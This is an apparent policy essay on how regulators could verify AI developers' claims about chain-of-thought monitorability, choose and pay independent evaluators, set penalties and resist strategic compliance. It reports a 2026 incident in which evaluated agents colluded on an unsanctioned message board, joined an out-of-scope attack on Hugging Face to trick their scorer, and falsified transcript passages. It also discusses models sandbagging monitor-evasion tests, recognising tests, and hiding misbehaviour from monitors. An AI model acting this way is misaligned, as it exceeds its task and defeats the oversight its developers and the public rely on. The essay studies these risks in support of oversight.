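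Suppose a developer reports that a monitor catches 80% of planted sabotage. An inspector runs the same monitor on 100 new cases, and it catches 62. If the claim were true, a result that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so the developer would need to explain the gap. With only 10 cases, a result of 6 would prove little, because the monitor would catch 6 or fewer about 12% of the time even if the claim were true.

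The inspector also has to know that the tested model is the one in use. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a model's weights, and it would change if anyone altered them. The inspector could compare the hashes of the tested model and the model in use without seeing the weights.

Some tests need deeper access, including permission to retrain a copy of the model. To measure how well a model can evade a monitor, Redwood Research would first give it a simple instruction to evade, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade. The training matters because a model might deliberately evade less well than it can. An evaluator could do the retraining on the developer's own machines.

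To check a claim about architecture, an inspector would ideally read the design documents and code and calculate the opaque serial depth. Davies and Bearman gave architecture a 3 for verifiability. Developers are wary of sharing their architectures, and Anthropic has warned that information about its own could easily leak. Redwood suggests that the inspector might not need to see the design, and could instead interview employees and give them a confidential way to report that the developer's figure is false.

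Relying on staff to report false figures could work because many people know how a leading model is built. If 40 engineers knew that a published figure was false and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. That assumes they decide independently, which is optimistic because they work for the same company, many own its shares, and each may expect someone else to report it.

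Developers' claims about their monitors are partly about how much AI activity the monitors cover. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that the company expanded its offline monitoring to cover "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". An inspector could test this claim by choosing agent runs at random from the company's usage records and looking for a matching monitoring record for each. If all of 300 runs had one, the inspector could be 95% confident that the monitor covered at least 99% of recorded runs. The inspector could compare the usage records with the computing time logged by the data center to check that they were complete, and could also stage misbehavior to see whether anyone responded. Details of how the monitor works should stay secret, since they could help people or models evade it.

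Training practices leave much less to inspect. Suppose a rule forbade developers to reward or penalize the text of a model's reasoning. If the finished model's reasoning looked innocent, the developer might have followed the rule or trained the model to leave out its bad plans. To tell which, an inspector would need the code that assigned rewards, the training data and the logs of many runs, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Davies and Bearman gave this item a 1 for verifiability.

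Even full access might not let an inspector determine whether training put pressure on a model's reasoning. The pressure can be indirect, and a model can also pick up habits from text written by an earlier model, so the inspector might have to investigate the earlier model's training too. Even the developer may not be entirely sure, as OpenAI wasn't with Astra.

An inspector could instead look for the effects of training by comparing the model's faithfulness before and after each stage. Davies and Bearman gave this comparison a score of 3. It doesn't reveal the training methods. A sharp drop in faithfulness would show the inspector which stage to examine, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had broken a rule.

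| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Who needs access | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model gets this score" | A repeat of the test on new cases | Evaluators who can read raw reasoning | Weights, design and training methods |
| "It has this architecture" | Design documents and code, or staff interviews | A few inspectors or interviewers | Everything except the depth figure |
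| "This monitor is in use" | Random checks of usage records and staged misbehavior | Evaluators with access to internal systems | How the monitor works |
| "We did not train on the reasoning" | Reward code, training logs, interviews and before-and-after tests | Evaluators with long and deep access | The methods, from the public but not from the inspector |

### What outsiders could see in 2026

Developers have already shown outsiders their models' raw reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first frontier risk report, covering February and March 2026. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, METR had access to the models' chains of thought and wrote a private report for each company. Trade secrets therefore didn't prevent access, though the companies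 approved which non-public evidence METR could use in public.

The Hugging Face incident was a harder test. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

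OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to investigate. Over six days on OpenAI's premises, they spoke with nine of its researchers and studied more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The reasoning showed, for instance, that agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. A list of commands could not have shown this, or supported the statement in Greenblatt's (2026) summary that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans.

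OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It defined the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the investigators read came from the last week. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, which didn't include whether its safeguards had worked or whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using too.

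The investigators' experience shows why an inspector should not rely on a sample chosen by the company. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It chose these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and checked whether they had the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A regulator could check a random sample from one record against another in the same way whenever both cover the same events.

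The investigators also relied heavily on AI. One person working full-time would need about 65 years to read all 1,300 transcripts if each contained two million tokens, and many were longer. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A few transcripts contained small passages that the agents had falsified as experiments. A regulator would want its own computing budget and, preferably, a model from a different developer to do the reading.

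Embedded evaluators get more time. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Sizov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in a few agreed categories, including model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

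An assessment that METR published the following month shows that readers may still have to take a lot on trust. It covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not monitorability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

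When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the missing information. Its head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote on December 4 that the information could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic may have good reason to keep such details from its rivals, but that reason applies less to a regulator bound by confidentiality, which could check the evaluators' conclusions against the full evidence.

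### Choosing a route

The cheapest approach would be to give qualified evaluators a legal right to see models' raw reasoning. Several teams could then test the same scores, and developers would have less control over when to allow access. Google DeepMind, for example, has stated that it may share raw reasoning if this is proportionate to a specific purpose, but for now it decides what is proportionate. Evaluators would learn little about training this way, and nothing about models the developer had not disclosed.

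Embedded evaluators are probably the best available check on training practices and on whether monitors are in use. They can talk to engineers, follow a model through training and notice when a report doesn't match what people do. But they may come to see problems as the company does, and providing them at every developer would be expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

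A government could set such standards by licensing independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check developers against public requirements. Davies and Bearman suggest that either an organization of this kind or embedded evaluators should repeat their audit with deeper access. Licensed organizations could apply the same tests to every developer, which would make the scores comparable. The government would need fewer experts of its own, but still enough to judge the organizations' work. The European Union is already considering who should qualify. Its AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' expertise and independence, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

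Staff interviews and whistleblower channels cost little and can reveal what documents leave out. They work best for clear facts that many employees know, such as whether a model passes unread numbers from one token to the next, and less well when few people know the facts or when employees could reasonably disagree about whether a training method put pressure on the reasoning. California's SB 53 already protects certain safety employees who report violations. A monitorability rule would also need to protect the engineers who design and train the models.

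Inspectors might one day use data center hardware to check how a model was trained. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep a detailed record of the training run, and an inspector could rerun parts of the training to see whether they produced the saved weights. In principle, the inspector could do this on secure machines without taking away the model or its data.

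Rerunning a small random sample of a training run could expose widespread violations but would probably miss brief ones. Suppose an inspector divides a run into 10,000 equal parts and reruns 60 of them, chosen at random, using 0.6% of the original compute. If the developer had used a forbidden method in 5% of the parts, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer had used it in only 0.1%, the chance would be about 6%. A short final stage of training can change how a model reasons, so inspectors would have to concentrate their reruns on the stages where a violation was most likely.

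Even a perfect rerun would prove only that the record was accurate. Someone would still have to read the reward code and decide whether it graded the reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works at the scale of a leading developer, and it would require ways to find chips that the developer hadn't declared. For a national rule, embedded evaluators could check many of the same things sooner. Data center checks would be more valuable for a treaty, since governments are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors talk freely with their engineers.

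A regulator could start by requiring every developer covered by the rule to provide access to raw reasoning and interviews about architecture. It could then place evaluators inside the few companies whose training practices matter most. After serious accidents, it would need the power to set the investigation's dates, questions and data. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, ideally through independent researchers. In his letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal asked whether the company had denied the Hugging Face investigators any information they requested. If OpenAI had been legally required to cooperate, the investigators could have asked for more, and a refusal would have had consequences.

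### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still write a misleading report if its income depends on the company it audits. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where many factories must have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Traditionally, each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 473 factories to either the old auditing system or a new one. Under the new system, factories were assigned auditors at random instead of choosing them, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more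 if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

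Some firms audited factories under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives, not a lack of skill or honest people. The researchers changed several things together, so they could not tell exactly how much each contributed.

There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results, and some have published unwelcome ones. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. METR also took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation or from Anthropic for its November assessment.

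But access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can, because developers decide whom to invite and an evaluator can do little without access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

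The evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that developers not own or govern the organizations that evaluate them, not have other significant business with them, and not make any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture, whose main business includes helping companies use AI, could have trouble meeting the second condition if much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

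Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) objects that the forum's more detailed standard doesn't cover pending job offers and cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing current findings. These criticisms concern the rules and don't show that any particular finding is wrong, but the objection about future access is hard to answer while access remains voluntary.

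The Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator should assign the evaluators and pay them from a fund to which all covered developers contribute. A developer should not be able to exclude an evaluator for an unfavorable report. A team of 20 evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, only 0.1% of a $10 billion compute budget.

The regulator should also have a second team repeat some of the work without warning. The second team can easily check scores by running the same model on new cases, and monitoring records by drawing another random sample. The regulator could pay evaluators more when these results match. Paying for matching judgments about training practices would be unwise, because the truth may never become clear and evaluators might learn to agree with one another. Having two teams judge those practices separately and publish their disagreements would be safer.

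Gujarat also had many auditing firms to choose from, while few people are qualified to evaluate leading AI models. Assigning evaluators at random would do little to make them independent if only two or three teams are available and all of them hope to work for the developers later. A regulator could require a waiting period before evaluators take jobs with developers, but that might make it even harder to recruit them. Licensing more organizations and paying to train evaluators would help, though not immediately.

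### How large the penalty must be

Verification will deter a developer only if breaking the rule costs more than it saves. For a developer that cares only about money, the condition is:

probability of detection × penalty > saving

Suppose a developer can train a model for $1 billion with a permitted design, but a forbidden looped design would need 15% less compute, saving $150 million. A 15% reduction is within the range measured in controlled experiments. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even if the developer were certain to be caught, a single penalty would equal less than 1% of the saving. At present, the penalty would apply only if the developer had also broken one of the law's existing requirements.

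| Probability of detection | Penalty needed to cancel a $150 million saving | Multiple of SB 53's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $1.25 billion | 1,250 |
| 25% | $600 million | 600 |
| 50% | $300 million | 300 |
| 82% | About $183 million | 183 |
| 100% | $150 million | 150 |

Two of these probabilities are rough estimates from the Gujarat figures. Under the old system, auditors reported violations at 7% of factories when 59% were violating the particulate limit, so they caught at most about 12% of violators. If better incentives reduced the number they missed by 80%, they would catch about 82%. AI evaluators may do better or worse, but the choice of auditor could matter a lot. At these rates, the penalty needed would fall from $1.25 billion to about $183 million without any improvement in the tests.

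EU penalties come closer to being large enough to deter violations. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, enough to deter this violation if the chance of detection were above 25%. But the EU would first have to adopt a monitorability rule.

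Large penalties are harder to justify when tests are imprecise, because an honest developer might fail one by chance. Deterrence depends on how much cheating raises a developer's chance of a penalty. If cheating raised that chance from 5% to 30%, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million to outweigh the $150 million saving, and a compliant developer would face an expected cost of at least $30 million. A regulator could reduce this risk by treating a bad score as grounds for an inspection and imposing the largest penalties only for clear violations, such as a false statement about architecture.

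Fines alone probably could not prevent a move to full latent reasoning if it proved as efficient as some researchers guess. With a tenfold saving, a model that would cost $1 billion to train with latent reasoning would cost $10 billion with a permitted design. The developer would save $9 billion by breaking the rule, so it would not be deterred even if it were sure to be fined $600 million. An order to stop using the model would deter it more, because it would lose the model's future profits as well as the $1 billion it had spent.

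## How firms could satisfy a rule without being monitorable

Inspections and large fines can discourage developers from lying about a score, but even a true score can mislead. A developer might pass the required test with a model that nobody can monitor well in ordinary use. This is strategic compliance, in which a firm meets a rule's measured terms without delivering what regulators wanted. Carmakers, local governments and surgeons have done it in ways that an AI developer could copy. A further problem, specific to monitorability, is that work to improve the score can destroy the evidence that monitors need.

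### Why effort moves to the measured task

Most jobs include some tasks that an employer can measure and others that it can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how to reward people in such jobs. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might then spend more time on the basic skills that the test covers and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Some might even cheat, as a teacher in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

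A developer's safety team faces a similar choice. Suppose 10 people are split between working on the situations that a required test covers and working on everything it leaves out. Each kind of work is useless without the other, so the public benefit is the number of people on one multiplied by the number on the other. An even split gives 5 × 5, or 25. If a regulator starts rewarding the company for its test score, and the staff find both tasks equally tiring, the company will move all 10 people to the test. The score will rise, but the benefit will fall to 10 × 0, or zero. If the reward also pays for 10 more staff, they will work on the test too, leaving the benefit at zero.

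Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in cases like this the best contract has no performance reward. The proof assumes that people will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. That is partly true of AI developers, who already use readable reasoning to catch models cheating during training.

Usually the choice is less stark. If the measure is accurate, the best reward for one more unit of measured work is:

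value of the measured work − (value of the unmeasured work × amount of it displaced)

Suppose a month of work on tested situations is worth $10 million to the public and a month on untested ones is worth $15 million. If each extra month on tested situations displaces 0.4 months on untested ones, the reward for it should be $10 million − (0.4 × $15 million), or $4 million. If it displaces 0.8 months, the same formula gives minus $2 million, and the regulator should not reward the test score. The two kinds of work can also help each other, and then the reward should exceed $10 million. The reward should be weaker if the measure is noisy and the firm dislikes risk.

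A regulator therefore needs to know how developers would raise their scores. A shallower architecture would probably also make a model easier to monitor in untested situations, so rewarding it would do little harm. Training the model on questions like those in the test might not make it easier to monitor in any other situation.

### A car that recognized the test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that fully activated their emissions controls only during government tests. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs closely matched the official test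 procedure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

Researchers at West Virginia University, not the EPA, discovered the problem by testing cars on the road. Krisher and Daly (2015) reported that critics considered the EPA's tests predictable and outdated. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, together about $7,300 per vehicle, on top of earlier settlements. It had been selling such cars since the 2009 model year, so the threat of punishment evidently did little to deter the company while the chance of getting caught seemed low.

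An AI developer could write software that recognized a regulator's questions and made the model reason at greater length. That would be fraud, and an inspector with access to the code might find it. But a language model can learn to behave differently in tests without such software. If a developer trains a model on the published tests, or on very similar tasks, the model may learn to explain itself fully only on those tasks, and the developer might not know.

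Comparing the weights of the tested and deployed models would not expose this, because the weights would be identical. The ability to recognize a test is real, since Apollo Research often saw signs of it in GPT-6 Astra.

### Test conditions that nobody drives in

Carmakers can also get flattering results without software like Volkswagen's. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) compared the official fuel consumption of cars in the Netherlands with their actual consumption, using records of 24 million refuelings. The records came from about 266,000 drivers, mostly of company cars, who entered their mileage at the pump.

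Before 2007, European law tied no policy directly to these official ratings, and real consumption was typically 12% to 20% higher than the official figure. The European Union then announced limits on carbon emissions as measured by the same laboratory test, and several countries began to tax cars on the result. The gap reached almost 55% for cars released in 2014, and it grew at all ten of the main brands in the data. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in the official ratings after the policy began was false.

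Carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the tests, and the rules did not clearly forbid submitting a modified car. Some carmakers taped over the seams in the bodywork, removed the side mirrors and roof racks, or overinflated the tires. Any difference between company-car drivers and other drivers could explain a sudden rise in the gap only if that difference also grew.

Buyers may have gained from carmakers' gaming of fuel ratings. Reynaert and Sallee simulated a rule requiring a 5% cut in average fuel consumption, which carmakers met entirely by gaming. Compared with honest compliance, buyers gained about €232 per household because cars cost less, and lost about €17 because false ratings led them to choose the wrong car. That left them about €215 better off, even though they were completely fooled by the ratings. The environment was worse off because the average new car used about 6% more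 fuel than under honest compliance and carmakers sold more cars. The result for buyers depends on how much honest compliance costs. When the simulation assumed fuel-saving technology so cheap that honest compliance would have saved buyers money, gaming cost them €375 per household.

The equivalent for monitorability is to monitor strongly in the evaluation and weakly in practice. Suppose a developer truthfully reports that its monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage. If it saves money by running that monitor on only a tenth of its agents' real work, it will catch about 9% of real sabotage. Customers might like the lower price, and those unharmed by the missed sabotage would have little reason to complain.

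A gap between the monitoring a developer evaluates and the monitoring it uses can arise without any intent to mislead. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the system was not running at the time. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose any important differences between the two. That would address this form of gaming directly, provided that an inspector checked how much of the real work the monitor covered.

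### Cleaner air on monitored days

Under the Clean Air Act, US counties must keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit. To save money, the EPA lets many monitoring sites take measurements only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to show that pollution near 1,193 of these sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones between 2001 and 2013.

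The average gap is about as large as the difference in pollution between weekdays and weekends, and that average includes many places and times with no gaming. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit.

Weather can't explain a pattern that repeats exactly every six days, and Zou found no such pattern around sites that took measurements every day. When a site on the six-day schedule closed, the gap there disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days it used to monitor. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions. They were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy.

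*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

If a monitorability rule covered only released models, a developer could keep those models easy to monitor and give its riskiest work, such as automated AI research, to internal prototypes. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of sabotage by the released model but only 40% by the prototype, and the prototype does 90% of the developer's internal agent tasks. If both models attempt sabotage at the same rate per task, the monitor catches only 44% of internal sabotage, while the developer can truthfully publish a figure of 80% for its released model.

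Extending the rule to internal use, as Hubinger's performance standard would, removes the easiest way to do this. The regulator would still have to decide when an experiment becomes a model covered by the rule, and developers could keep their prototypes just short of that point.

### Surgeons who turned away the sick

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery at each hospital, and later for each surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon can see risks that are missing from the state's data, and can improve a published rate by refusing patients who have them.

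Surgeons' published death rate can fall even as more patients die. Suppose 1,000 patients need surgery, 800 of them healthier and 200 sicker. Among the healthier patients, 1% die after an operation. Among the sicker ones, 10% die with an operation and 20% die without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 28 patients die, a rate of 2.8%. If they refuse the sicker patients, the published rate falls to 1%, but 48 patients die, 40 of them without surgery.

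*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by also following elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. These patients usually end up in a hospital even if a surgeon refuses to operate on them. The study compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than the national trend would predict, as measured by their hospital stays and costs in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change.

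Hospitals performed more bypass operations, but all of the increase went to healthier patients. Sicker heart attack patients did worse, and their chance of returning to the hospital with heart failure within a year rose by more than 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending increased for both groups. Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care, but most of them looked only at patients who had surgery.

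One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues judged that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so they could not tell whether surgeons later improved enough to change that judgment.

An AI developer could select models much as the surgeons selected patients. It might publish results for its flagship model and leave out a specialized coding agent with a worse score, or test a model only on tasks where its reasoning tends to be informative. Adjusting scores for task difficulty would only partly help, because the developer will know better than the regulator which tasks are hard to monitor. A regulator could follow the example of Dranove and colleagues and collect results for every model above a certain level of capability.

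Some selection would be good. For example, a bank might respond to a model's poor score by giving its most sensitive work to a more monitorable model, much as the sickest patients might go to the best hospitals.

### When a better score means less evidence

In all four cases, gaming the measure left the evidence intact. Researchers could still measure the exhaust from Volkswagen's cars, and hospitals still had records of the patients whom surgeons had refused. But when the evidence is a model's written reasoning, training can change it. Training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning can remove the signs of misbehavior without removing the misbehavior, so setting a target for a monitorability score may make models less monitorable.

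Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and its reasoning reveals 16 of these cases. The developer then trains it to produce fewer suspicious passages. Now the model cheats on 18 tasks, almost as many as before, but its reasoning reveals only 2 of them. The number of undetected cases has quadrupled, from 4 to 16. A regulator that counted only detected cases would see a fall from 16 to 2 and might credit the developer with an improvement.

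How badly this misleads a regulator depends on which score it uses. If the evaluator knows independently when the model cheated, a test would show the share of detected cases falling from 80% to 11%. The number of alarms, or a rating of how harmless the reasoning looks, would appear to improve as detection got worse, so neither should ever be a target.

Even the better test becomes less reliable once a developer trains for it. The developer could reward the model for admitting to the kinds of cheating in the test, which would raise the share detected without making the model more open about other kinds. Even without such training, choosing between versions of a model could have a milder form of the same effect. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer whose model becomes less monitorable during training might go back to an earlier version. That seems sensible as an occasional precaution,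 but a developer that compared 50 versions and always kept the one with the best score would be selecting partly for success on that particular test.

A rule that made developers publish their models' reasoning could do similar damage even without a score, because Korbak and colleagues foresee pressure on developers to make the reasoning "look safe". Letting only qualified evaluators see it reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it, because an evaluator's report could still quote an embarrassing passage.

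### What the remedies give up

Regulators have several ways to make gaming harder. Each gives up something that they would otherwise want from a rule.

| Remedy | Gaming it makes harder | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or rotating tests | Tuning a model to published tests | Comparability over time, and notice for honest developers |
| Several indicators at once | Improving one score at the expense of others | A simple ranking |
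| A ban on training against the monitor | Making reasoning look acceptable | Some training that might make models safer |
| Held-out audits | Tuning to published tests and choosing flattering ones | Public scrutiny of the tests |
| Reporting without a pass mark | Gaming to clear a threshold | The power to stop a model because of its score |

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any vehicle under whatever conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use, and that this could lengthen certification (EPA, 2015). Good Morning America quoted the agency's Chris Grundler as saying of the carmakers, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are."

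A developer facing a secret test of monitorability might not know what counted as good enough, whereas carmakers knew which emissions limits their cars had to meet. Changing the test also makes scores hard to compare. If one model scores 0.75 and its successor scores 0.65 on a new test, the new model may be less monitorable or the new test may be harder. The regulator can find out by running the new test on the old model too. If the old model scores 0.68, the harder test accounts for 0.07 of the fall and the change of model for the other 0.03. This roughly doubles the testing and requires the developer to keep old models available.

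Secret questions also don't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. Tasks drawn from real work would be harder to recognize, and unannounced test dates would help too. Zou found little sign of gaming on average around sites that took measurements every third day, though there was still some around those far from a daily monitor. Daily measurements cost $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measurements every sixth day. A regulator could probably automate many monitorability tests and run them often, so the extra cost might be modest compared with a developer's other expenses.

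Using several indicators makes it harder to hide a weakness. Davies and Bearman point out that if a developer gamed its faithfulness scores but neglected how often misbehavior evades its monitor, its published results would be visibly inconsistent. This is a good reason to use all five of their indicators instead of only the easiest one. But readers must then decide whether a model with better faithfulness and worse detection has improved. Combining the five into a single score would let a regulator rank models, but it would also show developers which indicator was easiest to inflate.

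Davies and Bearman propose letting developers choose their own tests. This would prevent developers from tuning their models to an official test, but they could choose tests that make them look good, and it would be harder to compare developers. Giving every developer a common test, plus other tests that change, would probably be a better compromise.

A ban on training against the monitor addresses the cause of the self-defeating effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when an employer can't measure an important task, it can restrict competing activities instead of offering rewards. Similarly, a regulator that can't tell whether a model's reasoning is honest can forbid the easiest way to fake honesty.

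The ban would be hard for inspectors to enforce, since claims about training practices are the hardest to verify and the pressure on the reasoning can be indirect. It might also block useful research. Korbak and colleagues caution that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its present form could rule out kinds of supervision that might make models safer. A narrower ban would apply only to the monitors and tasks used for official scores. Developers could still experiment with other kinds of supervision, as long as they reported what they had done and an evaluator checked the effect with a monitor that had not been used in training.

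That check is a held-out audit, in which the evaluator uses tasks and monitors the developer has not seen. Its most useful result may be the gap between the published and secret test scores, which resembles the gap between a car's official and real fuel consumption. Suppose a developer's last model scored 0.75 on the published test and 0.73 on the secret one, and its new model scores 0.85 and 0.60. The published score rose, but the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.25, which suggests that the developer tuned the model to the published test, deliberately or not.

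Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes, so they have to trust the evaluator, who should not depend on the developer for money or access. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record every question, and the evaluator will need new ones for the next audit. If the evaluator published the old questions after each audit, outsiders could then check the work.

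Reporting scores without a pass mark weakens the incentive to game them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that incentives should be weaker when important work goes unmeasured. Zou's results also support removing the pass mark, since the pollution gap was largest when counties were in danger of breaking the limit. But the surgeons had no pass mark, and some still avoided sick patients because published death rates put their reputations at stake. Removing the threshold would therefore reduce gaming without ending it, and it would also mean that a developer could publish a terrible score and carry on.

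A regulator could reduce the pressure further by keeping some scores confidential. Developers would then have less reason to inflate them for the public, but they would also lose the reassurance that their rivals were staying monitorable. The most sensible scores to keep private are those that developers can most easily fake through training, such as ratings of how acceptable the reasoning looks. Opaque serial depth is safer to publish because developers can't improve it by training the model to write more presentable reasoning.

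## Who would bear the costs

A monitorability rule would cost money even if developers couldn't game it, because it would require extra compute and evaluators' salaries and perhaps expose trade secrets. Developers would be legally responsible for paying, but they could recover much of the money from customers. The rule would also harm some people whose losses don't appear in developers' accounts, such as users whose private details turn up in a model's reasoning.

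### How much of the tax reaches customers

Suppose monitorability raises the cost of running a task from $1.00 to $1.30. Economists call the share of such an increase that ends up in the price "pass-through". If many developers sell the same service at constant cost, competition will have pushed the price down to $1.00. After the increase, no developer can charge less than $1.30 without losing money, so the price rises by the full 30 cents.

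A monopolist would raise its price by only 15 cents if demand is linear, meaning that each extra cent on the price loses the same number of sales. Say customers buy 100 tasks an hour for every dollar that the price is below $3. The monopolist's hourly profit is then:

profit = (price − cost) × 100 × (3 − price)

The monopolist's profit is highest when its price is halfway between its cost per task and $3, the price at which customers would stop buying. That price is $2.00 before the cost increase and $2.15 after it. Sales fall from 100 tasks an hour to 85, and hourly profit falls from $100 to about $72. Customers lose about $14 an hour, counting both the higher price and the tasks they no longer buy, so the monopolist loses about twice as much as they do.

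Most markets fall between these two cases. If a few developers sell identical services, face linear demand and each decide how much capacity to offer, a standard model of competition gives:

price rise = cost rise × developers under the rule ÷ (all developers + 1)

If there are five developers and the rule covers all of them, the price rises by 25 cents. If it covers only three, the price rises by just 15 cents. Those three then lose 15 cents on every task they sell, while the other two earn 15 cents more per task.

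The market for leading models in late 2026 is closer to competition than to monopoly. Programmers can often switch models by changing one setting. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists price cuts by the two companies between July and September and thinks the companies were reacting to each other. Woolf also cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, showing that the average cost of a token had fallen to 43% of its April level. On September 22, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other, which Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, described as part of a price war.

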